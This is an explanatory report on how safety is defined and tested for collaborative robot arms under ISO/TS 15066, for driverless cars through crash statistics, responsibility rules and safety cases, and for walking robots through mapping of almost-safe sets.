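Of the body parts listed, a free hand can tolerate the highest arm speed because it is light and the blow pushes it aside. If a table edge stops the hand from moving, its tolerable speed becomes the lowest listed. The tolerable speed for the lower leg barely changes when the leg is blocked, because ISO already assigns it the weight of the whole body on the grounds that a standing person can't pull a leg back.

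The safe speed therefore also depends on direction. An arm moving down towards a workbench can trap a hand, so it is limited to 0.31 m/s, but it could move up at 1.36 m/s if nothing is above it. In the report's terms, the arm's safe set is asymmetric, even though its mass is the same in both directions.

### Where the pain limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, such contact must not cause more than the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. To find out where pain begins, researchers pressed on volunteers until they said it hurt.

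*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest of the studies behind the specification, carried out at the University of Mainz. The team tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. A machine pushed a square plunger with rounded edges and an area of about 1.9 square centimetres three times against each of 29 points on the body. The team did not test the eyes, the larynx or the female breast. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons per second, and the volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became painful.

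Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the pad of the forefinger of the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 35 newtons and another tenth felt none until at least 102. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, while age made little difference. The team recorded 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. Muttray and colleagues concluded that these thresholds are a safe limit for clamping forces on healthy people but do not readily carry over to people who are ill.

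The specification nevertheless allows 140 newtons of sustained force on the hand, well above the level at which most of these volunteers felt pain in a fingertip. The difference depends partly on the shape of whatever presses on the skin. The permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches a ceiling (Behrens and Pliske, 2019, *Human-Robot Collaboration*). A pressure limit applies to narrow surfaces such as the Mainz plunger, and the force ceiling applies to broad, blunt ones, so the installer has to check both.

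Behrens and Pliske also report that most limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional, because no complete set of measurements existed in 2016. The Mainz tests covered only slow clamping, so the doubling for brief contact rests on other evidence. Behrens and Pliske therefore tested blows as well as clamping at the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, on groups of 10 to 40 volunteers. A weighted pendulum struck each volunteer at gradually increasing speeds until the person said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow. Muttray and colleagues had pressed slowly on the neck muscle, but the doctors on this project excluded it because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness.

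A force limit based on pain depends on whose pain threshold is used, even when the measurements are good. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the third quartile as the representative value under ISO/TS 15066. At that force, three-quarters of the people tested have already begun to feel pain. The same study found that pain began below the specification's limits and became unbearable only above them, with minor bruising in very few people. A collision at the limit would therefore cause many workers some pain but injure few, and that may be a sensible standard.

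Other experiments have not produced consistent pain thresholds. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* measured the thresholds for blows at two points on the body in 37 adults aged 19 to 32. Its results differed considerably from earlier ones, and it attributes the difference to the contact conditions in each study.

### Safe at full reach, unsafe closer in

Kirschner and colleagues tested whether the calculated speeds keep real arms below the limits. They chose a case that the specification classifies in two contradictory ways, in which an arm pins a worker's hand to a table, senses the contact and backs away at once. The contact is sustained under one definition because the hand cannot recoil, but brief under another because it ends quickly.

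The permitted speed depends heavily on whether the hand is treated as free to move or trapped. For the UR10e, Kirschner and colleagues calculated 1.25 m/s for a free hand and 0.28 m/s for a trapped one. They did not test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 newtons their measuring device could withstand. Both speeds are slightly lower than the formula gives, which should have left some margin.

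They then drove four arms into the device at the speeds calculated for a trapped hand. They did this at two points, one 10 to 20 centimetres closer to the arm's base than the other. The force limit was 280 newtons.

| Arm | Speed (m/s) | Force closer to the base (N) | Force further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
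| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Three of the four arms passed at the outer point and failed at the inner one, so a tester who measured only at the outer point would have approved them. The specification's rule for the robot's mass can't predict this difference, because it gives the same mass whatever the arm's position.

A more exact formula calculates the effective mass from the arm's posture and direction of motion. For the Franka Emika arm, it gave 2.9 kilograms instead of 5.54, which raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s. The measured forces then rose to 413 and 347 newtons, so the arm failed at both points. The cruder rule had overestimated the mass, which compensated for part of the error elsewhere in the model. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that a usable model would also need to include how quickly each arm senses contact and how far it travels while braking. For the back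 and shoulders, the formula mostly set the speed limit lower than necessary.

The tool also changes the permitted speed. A 5-kilogram gripper would add enough mass to the UR10e to lower the limit for the chest from 0.61 to 0.53 m/s. The tool's shape matters too, but researchers disagree about how much. Zanella and colleagues interpret the tabulated forces as limits for a contact area of at most one square centimetre. By their reading, doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. If the forces are instead the upper limit that Behrens and Pliske describe, a larger pad doesn't permit a higher speed, and an installer who followed Zanella and colleagues would run the arm too fast.

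Padding can also sense contact and trigger the arm's emergency stop. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests of a soft cover that does this. With the cover, an arm could move at 0.45 m/s and stay within the force limits, compared with the 0.13 m/s that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes for clamping.

### What compliance leaves open

An installation that complies by monitoring distance will stop before contact if people walk no faster than assumed and the sensors and brakes perform as specified. One that complies by limiting force keeps contact below the pain limits at the points and for the body parts that the installer considered. In the risk assessment, the installer has to establish which body parts the arm could hit, where it could trap them, and whether the tool or workpiece is sharp. If the installer overlooks a place where a hand could get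 stuck, the arm may run at four times the speed it should.

Measuring the force is more reliable than calculating it, but it takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part. They estimate 5.2 hours for three points and two body parts, and the installer has to repeat the work whenever the cell changes. They consider this uneconomical for factories that rearrange their cells often, and propose publishing maps of each arm's collision forces so that installers can start close to the right speed. They also object to pain as a criterion, because a risk assessment is supposed to be based on the severity of injury, which pain does not measure.

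The people who write the standards emphasise clarity. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group and works for Universal Robots, said the 2025 revision brings "much-needed clarity and structure" (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). In Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, one of the drafters argues that explicit requirements at least give everyone a common baseline for comparing safety. The new edition also has an annex on validating force-limited installations, which addresses part of the complaint about testing.

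These replies don't address the numbers. ISO made the annex on separation distance *normative*, so an installer who claims conformity has to follow it, but the annex on contact limits is *informative*, which means it is only guidance. ISO acknowledged in ISO/TS 15066 that the limits rested on few data and might need revision. Behrens and Pliske offered new measured limits in 2019, but according to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 standard kept the old ones.

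## A driverless car: safety as a crash rate, as blamelessness and as acceptable risk

The standards for factory arms limit how hard an arm may hit each part of the body. Similar limits would be of little use for a driverless car, because a collision can kill a pedestrian even at ordinary city speeds. The car also can't avoid every collision, because other drivers cause some of them. The people who make, regulate and study these cars therefore define safety in other ways. Under one definition, a safe car crashes less often than human drivers do. Under another, it never causes a crash. Under a third, it may crash and even cause crashes, provided the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

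### How many miles prove a fatality rate

A crash rate is easy to define but slow to measure, because deaths are rare. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

1. Let p be the human rate, 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 deaths per mile. A car with this rate gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − p.
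2. If each mile is independent of the others, the car gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. For 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough that a car as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for n gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p, which is 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death to show that they match the human fatality rate. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that advantage. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show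 that the fleet matches the human injury rate.

The calculation holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Driverless cars often get new software. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that changing a single line of the planning software means starting the count again. In practice, a small update probably leaves most of the old evidence relevant, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

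### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo, a robotaxi company, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
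|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less frequent, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86 percent less frequent.

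The human figures come from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if something touched its car. If one of its cars makes two other vehicles swerve into each other, the crash doesn't count, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

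Police don't hear about every crash, so Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, its advantage in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look better than they are.

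The human group also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of people's cars explains little of the difference.

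Another limitation, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The cities also get hardly any snow. These limitations don't suggest that the 82 percent difference on city streets comes from how the crashes were counted, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check. But we can't tell from the record how the same car would do on a freeway or an icy country road.

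Waymo's record doesn't settle the question of deaths either. Waymo publishes no separate death rate, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The figure also uses the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads. And Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its hardware and software, most of which have since changed.

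### What a single rate leaves out

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an average over very different situations. In collisions with other vehicles at intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. An engineer deciding what to fix next would need this breakdown as well as the overall rate.

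The rate also depends on where the company sends its cars. Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If those rates held, Waymo could lower its average by moving cars from Los Angeles to Austin, without improving the cars.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, put this in mathematical form. They describe a scenario x by its starting state and everything the surrounding vehicles then do. If D is the set of scenarios that are dangerous for a particular car, its crash rate is

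P(D) = ∫ P(x) · 1[x is in D] dx,

where P(x) is the probability of the scenario and the bracketed term is 1 for a dangerous scenario and 0 for any other. The car's behaviour determines which scenarios belong to D, while traffic determines how much each one counts.

A change in driving conditions can therefore change which of two cars has the lower crash rate. Suppose car A crashes twice per million miles by day and ten times per million at night, while car B crashes four times per million at any hour. If a tenth of the driving is at night, A averages 2.8 crashes per million miles and looks safer than B. If half of it is, A averages 6 and looks more dangerous. A taxi company that works mostly at night should buy B, even if the published averages favour A.

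### Estimating rare crashes sooner

Simulation can speed up the search for rare crashes, but in ordinary simulated traffic, as in real traffic, dangerous events are rare. *Importance sampling* makes them more frequent in the test and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is one per million encounters, so a tester who copied real traffic would wait a long time to see a crash. If the tester makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 1,000 encounters will produce about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are then 50,000 times as frequent as in real traffic, so the tester counts each crash as 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimate is 50 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,000, or one crash per million encounters, which matches the true rate.

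Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply this to whole traffic scenes. They first build simulated traffic from recordings of human drivers. To produce realistic crashes, they make the simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjust how often until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. At each time step, the program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test and makes it behave dangerously more often, while the other vehicles drive normally. To weight each run, they divide the real probability of what the other vehicles did at each time step by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios together.

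The weights are only as accurate as the traffic model. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 20,000 encounters instead of once in 100,000, the estimate in the example is five times too low. Running more tests would only make the tester more certain of the wrong number. Weng and colleagues object to the method because the assumed frequency of each event is hard to justify.

The method can also concentrate on the wrong situations. To decide which manoeuvres are dangerous, Liu and colleagues' program uses a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the car under test. If the car fails where a person would cope easily, the program is unlikely to make that situation more frequent. This could matter in practice, because Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. In theory the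 estimate is still correct on average, but such failures may take almost as long to find as in ordinary simulation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that even if a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, it may be wrong about the next, because people react to the car. An update might make the car do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't get confused in the same way, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

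### A car that is never to blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance systems, proposed a definition of safety that doesn't require crash statistics. They first argue that absolute safety is impossible. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other cars, can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and could avoid that situation only by staying in the car park.

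*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) instead requires the car never to cause a crash. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The calculation assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes more gently. The minimum distance is

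d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it must then apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

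- During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
- The rear car must therefore start at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres behind.

The proof that this distance is enough starts from the moment the gap first becomes too short, which must come before any collision. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the required response. If the rear car responds as required, it either restores a safe gap or stops in time, and the argument starts again from there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to several lanes and show that if everyone followed the rules, nobody would collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, has separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other.

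The set of safe states under this rule isn't convex. A car moving at 20 m/s is safe 65.4 metres behind a stationary car, and 40.4 metres behind one moving at 20 m/s. Halfway between those two states, it is 52.9 metres behind a car moving at 10 m/s, which is unsafe because it needs 59.1 metres. The gap is too short because halving the front car's speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues prove that the set of safe car-following scenarios is convex, but only for a car whose acceleration depends linearly on the gap and the two speeds. Their scenarios are also whole sequences of events, whereas this rule judges a single state by the worst that could follow.

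A car that obeys RSS can still be hit, for example by a distracted driver who runs into the back of it at a red light. It can also hit another car. Suppose the front car in the example strikes a fallen tree and stops instantly. The rear car, 40.4 metres back and obeying the rule, could hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Because the front car decelerated at more than 8 m/s², the rear car is not to blame under RSS, even though its passengers could be hurt.

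A larger B would prevent this crash but make the car drive too cautiously. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping dead at any moment, it would need to stay 65.4 metres back at this speed, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such a rule would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose values such as B. Under RSS, whoever chooses B therefore still decides, once for all cars, how much risk is tolerable.

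In ordinary driving, too, a car can be blameless and still crash often. If it often brakes sharply for no good reason, it may be hit from behind repeatedly. At least under the first rule, those crashes are the fault of the drivers behind, who should have kept their distance. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, count a car's hard braking as unsafe behaviour if it causes the vehicle behind to run into the car, even when the car was avoiding another hazard.

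Finally, the proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that the car detects its surroundings correctly. In one incident, a robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. A rule about following distance can't prevent a crash if the car measures the distance from the wrong part of the bus. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, using recorded data and independent sensors, so that part of the argument again depends on statistics.

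### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the third definition to ISO 26262, a car industry standard that deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". A companion standard, ISO 21448, applies the same idea to a car that works as designed but whose design can't cope with the situation, for example because a sensor's range is too short.

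The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses similar words and can act against "a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety". Koopman and Widen say the agency usually looks for a pattern of incidents with a common cause and has not traditionally weighed a vehicle's overall benefits against its harms. A car with an excellent crash rate could therefore still face a recall.

No measurement can show that a risk is reasonable, so companies make a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Waymo's starts from the claim that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. The company groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks the evidence against those criteria before it releases a new version. Its methods cover the vehicle's hardware and software, how the vehicle drives, and how the service is run.

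For example, one branch of a safety case might claim that the car deals acceptably with children who run out from behind parked vans. The company would have to define "acceptably", perhaps as avoiding at least as many collisions as an alert human driver would. It would then need tests showing that the car meets this standard, and evidence that the tests resemble real streets. A reviewer can challenge the definition, the tests or the evidence.

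Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver when it tests collision avoidance. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations give some evidence about deaths without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but they cover only crashes that human drivers have already had.

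Waymo uses its crash statistics to check this process after release, and says explicitly that they are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. This is sensible, because a crash rate can't justify putting the first car on the road. But the argument for release, which matters more, is also harder for outsiders to examine. Anyone can download Waymo's crash data and repeat the comparison, whereas Liu and colleagues complain that companies disclose little about their test procedures.

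A company writing a safety case also has a lot of freedom. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safe vehicle as one with acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case". Koopman and Widen note that the company therefore decides what "safe" means before it shows that its car meets the definition. The standard limits that freedom with long lists of things to consider and requires the company to keep monitoring the car after release.

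### Safety as a set of constraints

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think all these definitions focus too much on crashes and total risk. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which got in the way of emergency crews. A robotaxi may stop in its lane when its software can't determine what to do, which reduces the car's own risk of a crash but can delay a fire engine. Nobody could definitively show that such a delay had injured anyone, and a stopped car that nothing hits doesn't add to the crash rate.

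A worse case occurred in October 2023, when another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian too. It stopped, lost track of the person underneath, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. This counts as one serious crash in a crash rate, and the dragging changes the count only if it makes the injury more severe. Blame for the first impact looks very different from blame for the dragging, and a following-distance rule covers neither event. A safety case should have covered the dragging, but would have done so only if someone had thought of a person trapped under the car.

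Koopman and Widen also object to adding up harms as if it didn't matter who suffers them. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which many people would reject. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a trade, since crashes that injure pedestrians have fallen even more than injury crashes overall. But if a company reported only its total, readers couldn't check for one.

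Koopman and Widen propose to call a car acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it satisfies a set of constraints. A limit on total risk would normally be one constraint. Others might limit the risk to a particular group, require cars to clear the road for fire engines, or forbid them to break traffic laws. One carmaker had to recall a system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider the risk unreasonable even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions. They also want the car to recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for and to respond safely, since there is no driver to do so.

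This definition describes what people expect from a car on a public road better than any single number does, but it also makes safety harder to establish. Koopman and Widen count it as a safety problem if robotaxis draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, although no engineer could test a car for that. Their definition refers to constraints imposed by "stakeholders" but doesn't settle who qualifies or which constraint should take priority when two conflict. For example, a fire crew may need a robotaxi to move at once while a person trapped underneath needs it to stay still.

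## Six walking controllers mapped by repeated simulated tests

A crash rate shows how often a driverless car fails, but not in which situations. Weng and colleagues proposed a test for walking robots that maps the states from which a robot stays on its feet and gives an upper limit on how often it falls when it starts from one of them.

Weng and colleagues mapped six controllers for three two-legged robots. Rabbit moves only in a vertical plane, so it can't fall sideways. Cassie and Digit move in all three dimensions, and Digit is a humanoid. The controllers date from 2019 to 2022. Guillermo Castillo, one of the study's authors, had developed five of them with colleagues using a method called hybrid zero dynamics (HZD). This method treats walking as smooth motion interrupted by the impact of each footstep. Three of the five also use reinforcement learning and are labelled HZDRL. The sixth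 controller, Cassie-RPPO, is a neural network with a memory, which Weng and colleagues retrained from another group's published code.

All the tests took place in the MuJoCo simulator, and the only failure was falling over.

### The robot and the tester as one system

The equation used at the start to define a safe set, s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t)), covers the tester as well as the robot. The tester chooses inputs, such as speed commands, by a fixed rule, the *testing policy* π. Written out, the equation is

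s(t+1) = f_s(s(t), π(s(t); ω_u(t)); ω_s(t)),

where ω_s stands for the disturbances to the robot and ω_u for any randomness in the tester's rule. A harsher tester therefore gives a different f and possibly a different map, even if nothing about the robot has changed.

In the simplest test, the state consists of the robot's current walking speed and the speed it has to reach next. In the state (1.5, 0.2), the robot is walking at 1.5 m/s and is commanded to slow to 0.2 m/s. Everything else counts as a disturbance, including which foot is on the ground when the command arrives. Weng and colleagues assume that these disturbances follow an unknown pattern that stays the same throughout the test.

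Each run lasts at most ten seconds. If the robot leaves the range of states under study without falling, the record repeats its last state inside the range until the robot returns. Going too fast is therefore not a failure as long as the robot stays upright. The robot also doesn't have to reach the commanded speed, so one that ignored every command but kept walking would get a perfect map.

### What "almost safe" means

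No finite number of tests can show that a robot subject to random disturbances will never fall. Weng and colleagues therefore relax the definition of a safe set in two ways.

The first concerns resolution. They cover the set with a finite number of starting points, each representing all states within a distance δ. In the speed-change test, δ is 0.2 m/s for both speeds, so a run that starts at 1.0 m/s with a command to slow to 0.6 m/s represents every change from a speed between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s to one between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s.

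Second, the set is *almost safe* if a run from a randomly drawn starting point leads to a fall with probability at most ε. As ε and δ shrink towards zero, the almost safe set becomes a safe set in the strict sense.

The tester also has to decide how many runs without a fall are enough. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation for driverless cars, with miles instead of runs. If a set is not almost safe, the probability that N independent runs from random starting points all finish without a fall is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the chance of approving such a set at or below an accepted level β, the tester chooses N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

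For ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, this is −6.908 / −0.0202 = 341.9, so the tester needs 342 clean runs. The tester can then be 99.9 percent confident that the robot falls in at most 2 percent of runs. The runs must also stay inside the set, because the test gives no evidence about what happens after a run leaves it.

The number is much smaller than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, mostly because the permitted failure rate is much higher. To show with the same confidence that a robot falls at most once in a million runs, a tester would need about 6.9 million runs without a fall.

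### How the algorithm draws the map

The theorem can check a set that someone proposes, but for a new robot nobody knows which set to propose. The algorithm finds one by trial and error:

1. It starts with a set of candidate states, usually much larger than the robot can handle.
2. It draws a starting point at random and runs the test.
3. If the robot falls, it removes the states recorded in that run, together with all the states that earlier runs have linked to them. The next runs start from the remaining points closest to the failure, because other unsafe states are likely to be nearby.
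4. If the robot stays up but reaches safe states that the set doesn't yet cover, the algorithm adds them.
5. If the robot stays up and nothing changes, the run counts as clean. Any fall or change to the set puts the count back to zero.
6. When the count reaches N, the algorithm stops, and the remaining set is the map.

Removing the linked states makes sense because a state that leads to an unsafe state is unsafe too. It also makes the algorithm strict, since one fall can remove several starting points, including some from which the robot had stayed upright.

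*Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, an earlier paper on driverless cars by Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), explains why the method both removes and adds states. It proves that simpler searches can fail however long they run. A search that only removes states may discard safe ones along with an unsafe neighbour, while one that only explores outwards from a safe state can find the region it started in but may never find a second, separate one. The combined method finds all the safe regions in the limit of infinitely many runs and an ever finer grid, provided the first grid is fine enough to put a starting point in each region. A real test stops before that limit, so it may miss a small safe region.

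The method also has some support from a case where the safe set can be worked out in theory. In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) simulated two wheeled robots that avoid each other using control barrier functions, the rule that kept the cart away from the wall. The sampled map matched the theoretical safe set where the robots were moving apart, but it was smaller where they were heading towards each other. The theory assumes that the controller adjusts its commands continuously, but the simulated one did so only every 0.1 seconds, so the robots needed extra room.

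The map left out about 1.08 percent of the collision-free states, very close to the 1.09 percent collision rate in 50,000 ordinary random tests. Drawing the map took about 5,250 runs. The map's size can also depend on ε. At larger values, a tester who steered the second robot towards the first got a smaller map than one who didn't. The two maps reached about the same size only at ε = 0.001, a twentieth of the value used for the 342 runs.

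### Speeding up and slowing down

In the first test, the walking robots changed speed on flat ground. A robot had to be walking within 0.1 m/s of its current target speed before it received the next command. The table shows the results from the maps.

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Rabbit-HZDRL | Can speed up to as much as 1.5 m/s, but falls easily when it has to stop abruptly from a high speed |
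| Cassie-HZDRL | Unsafe for abrupt changes in either direction |
| Cassie-HZD | Safe set slightly larger than that of Digit-HZD, with the opposite strengths |
| Digit-HZD | Safe set about the same size as that of Cassie-HZD, with the opposite strengths |
| Digit-HZDRL | Can speed up and slow down safely within its range |
| Cassie-RPPO | Can speed up and slow down safely within its range |

Slowing from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s was one of the unsafe changes for Rabbit. A fall rate averaged over all speed changes would not have shown this, and neither would a test of speed increases alone.

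Cassie-HZD and Digit-HZD best show why mapping safe sets is useful. Their safe sets are almost the same size, so a single score based on size would rate them about equal, but one copes with sudden acceleration and the other with sudden braking. A robot that has to stop when a child steps in front of it needs the second ability much more. Weng and colleagues conclude that calling one robot safer than another can be misleading.

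Digit-HZDRL and Cassie-RPPO look best here, but Weng and colleagues found unsafe states for both when they switched the speed command back and forth at regular intervals. The first map couldn't show this because it includes only commands given after the robot has settled at its current speed.

Weng and colleagues repeated each search with five random seeds, which determine the simulator's random choices. They compared the five maps by dividing the number of states that appear in all five by the number that appear in at least one. With β = 0.001, this ratio was 1 for all six controllers, so each controller's five maps were identical. With the looser β = 0.01, the lowest ratio was 0.9.

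This is good evidence that the maps don't depend on luck. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since five searches on the same grid will all miss an unsafe state that lies between two grid points. The same team also ran all the repetitions with the same software. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (Capito, Castillo and Weng, 2024) later set a harder requirement, that different testers should get similar results for the same robot.

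The paper gives ε for this test as 0.05 in the text but 0.02 in the caption to the maps. With 0.05, the test requires only 135 clean runs, and the robot may fall in up to one run in 20.

### Walking on slopes

The next comparison used the two Digit controllers and added the slope of the ground as a third number in the state. Digit-HZDRL's map contains every combination of slope and speed change on Digit-HZD's map, plus others, so in this case Weng and colleagues do call Digit-HZDRL safer.

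The paper reports the number of runs only for Digit-HZDRL. Over 15 searches, five for each of the three tests described so far, the algorithm took an average of 619 runs, with a spread of 52. An average of 116 ended in a fall or failed before the test had properly begun. The final 342 clean runs made up more than half of the total. At ten seconds each, 619 runs amount to less than two hours of walking.

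Weng and colleagues consider the method feasible for real robots with suitable equipment. The main difficulty would be the falls, not the time the tests take. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) warns that collecting failures exhaustively on physical humanoids is prohibitively expensive and may severely damage them. Without real tests, the maps describe only how the robots behave in the MuJoCo simulator.

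### What 342 clean runs guarantee

The guarantee applies to a starting point drawn at random from the map, not to each starting point. One robot in the study fell in 3 trials out of 10 when it had to go from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s. Suppose this speed change is one of 64 starting points in a map, and the robot never falls from the other 63. The probability of a fall from a random starting point is then 0.3/64, or about 0.5 percent. This is well below 2 percent, so the set counts as almost safe even though it contains a starting point from which the robot falls 30 percent of the time.

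The final runs may not expose the problem either. The chance that 342 runs include no fall is (1 − 0.3/64)³⁴², or 20 percent. The algorithm might have found the fall earlier, during its search, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. To get the same assurance for every starting point separately, the tester would need 342 runs without a fall from each of the 64, or 21,888 in total.

The guarantee also weakens over time because, unlike in a strictly safe set, each new run may add another 2 percent chance of falling. If a robot fell at exactly this rate and each run were an independent random draw, it would be more likely than not to fall within 35 runs, or just under six minutes of speed changes. The robots in the study may well do much better, but 342 runs without a fall are not enough to establish that.

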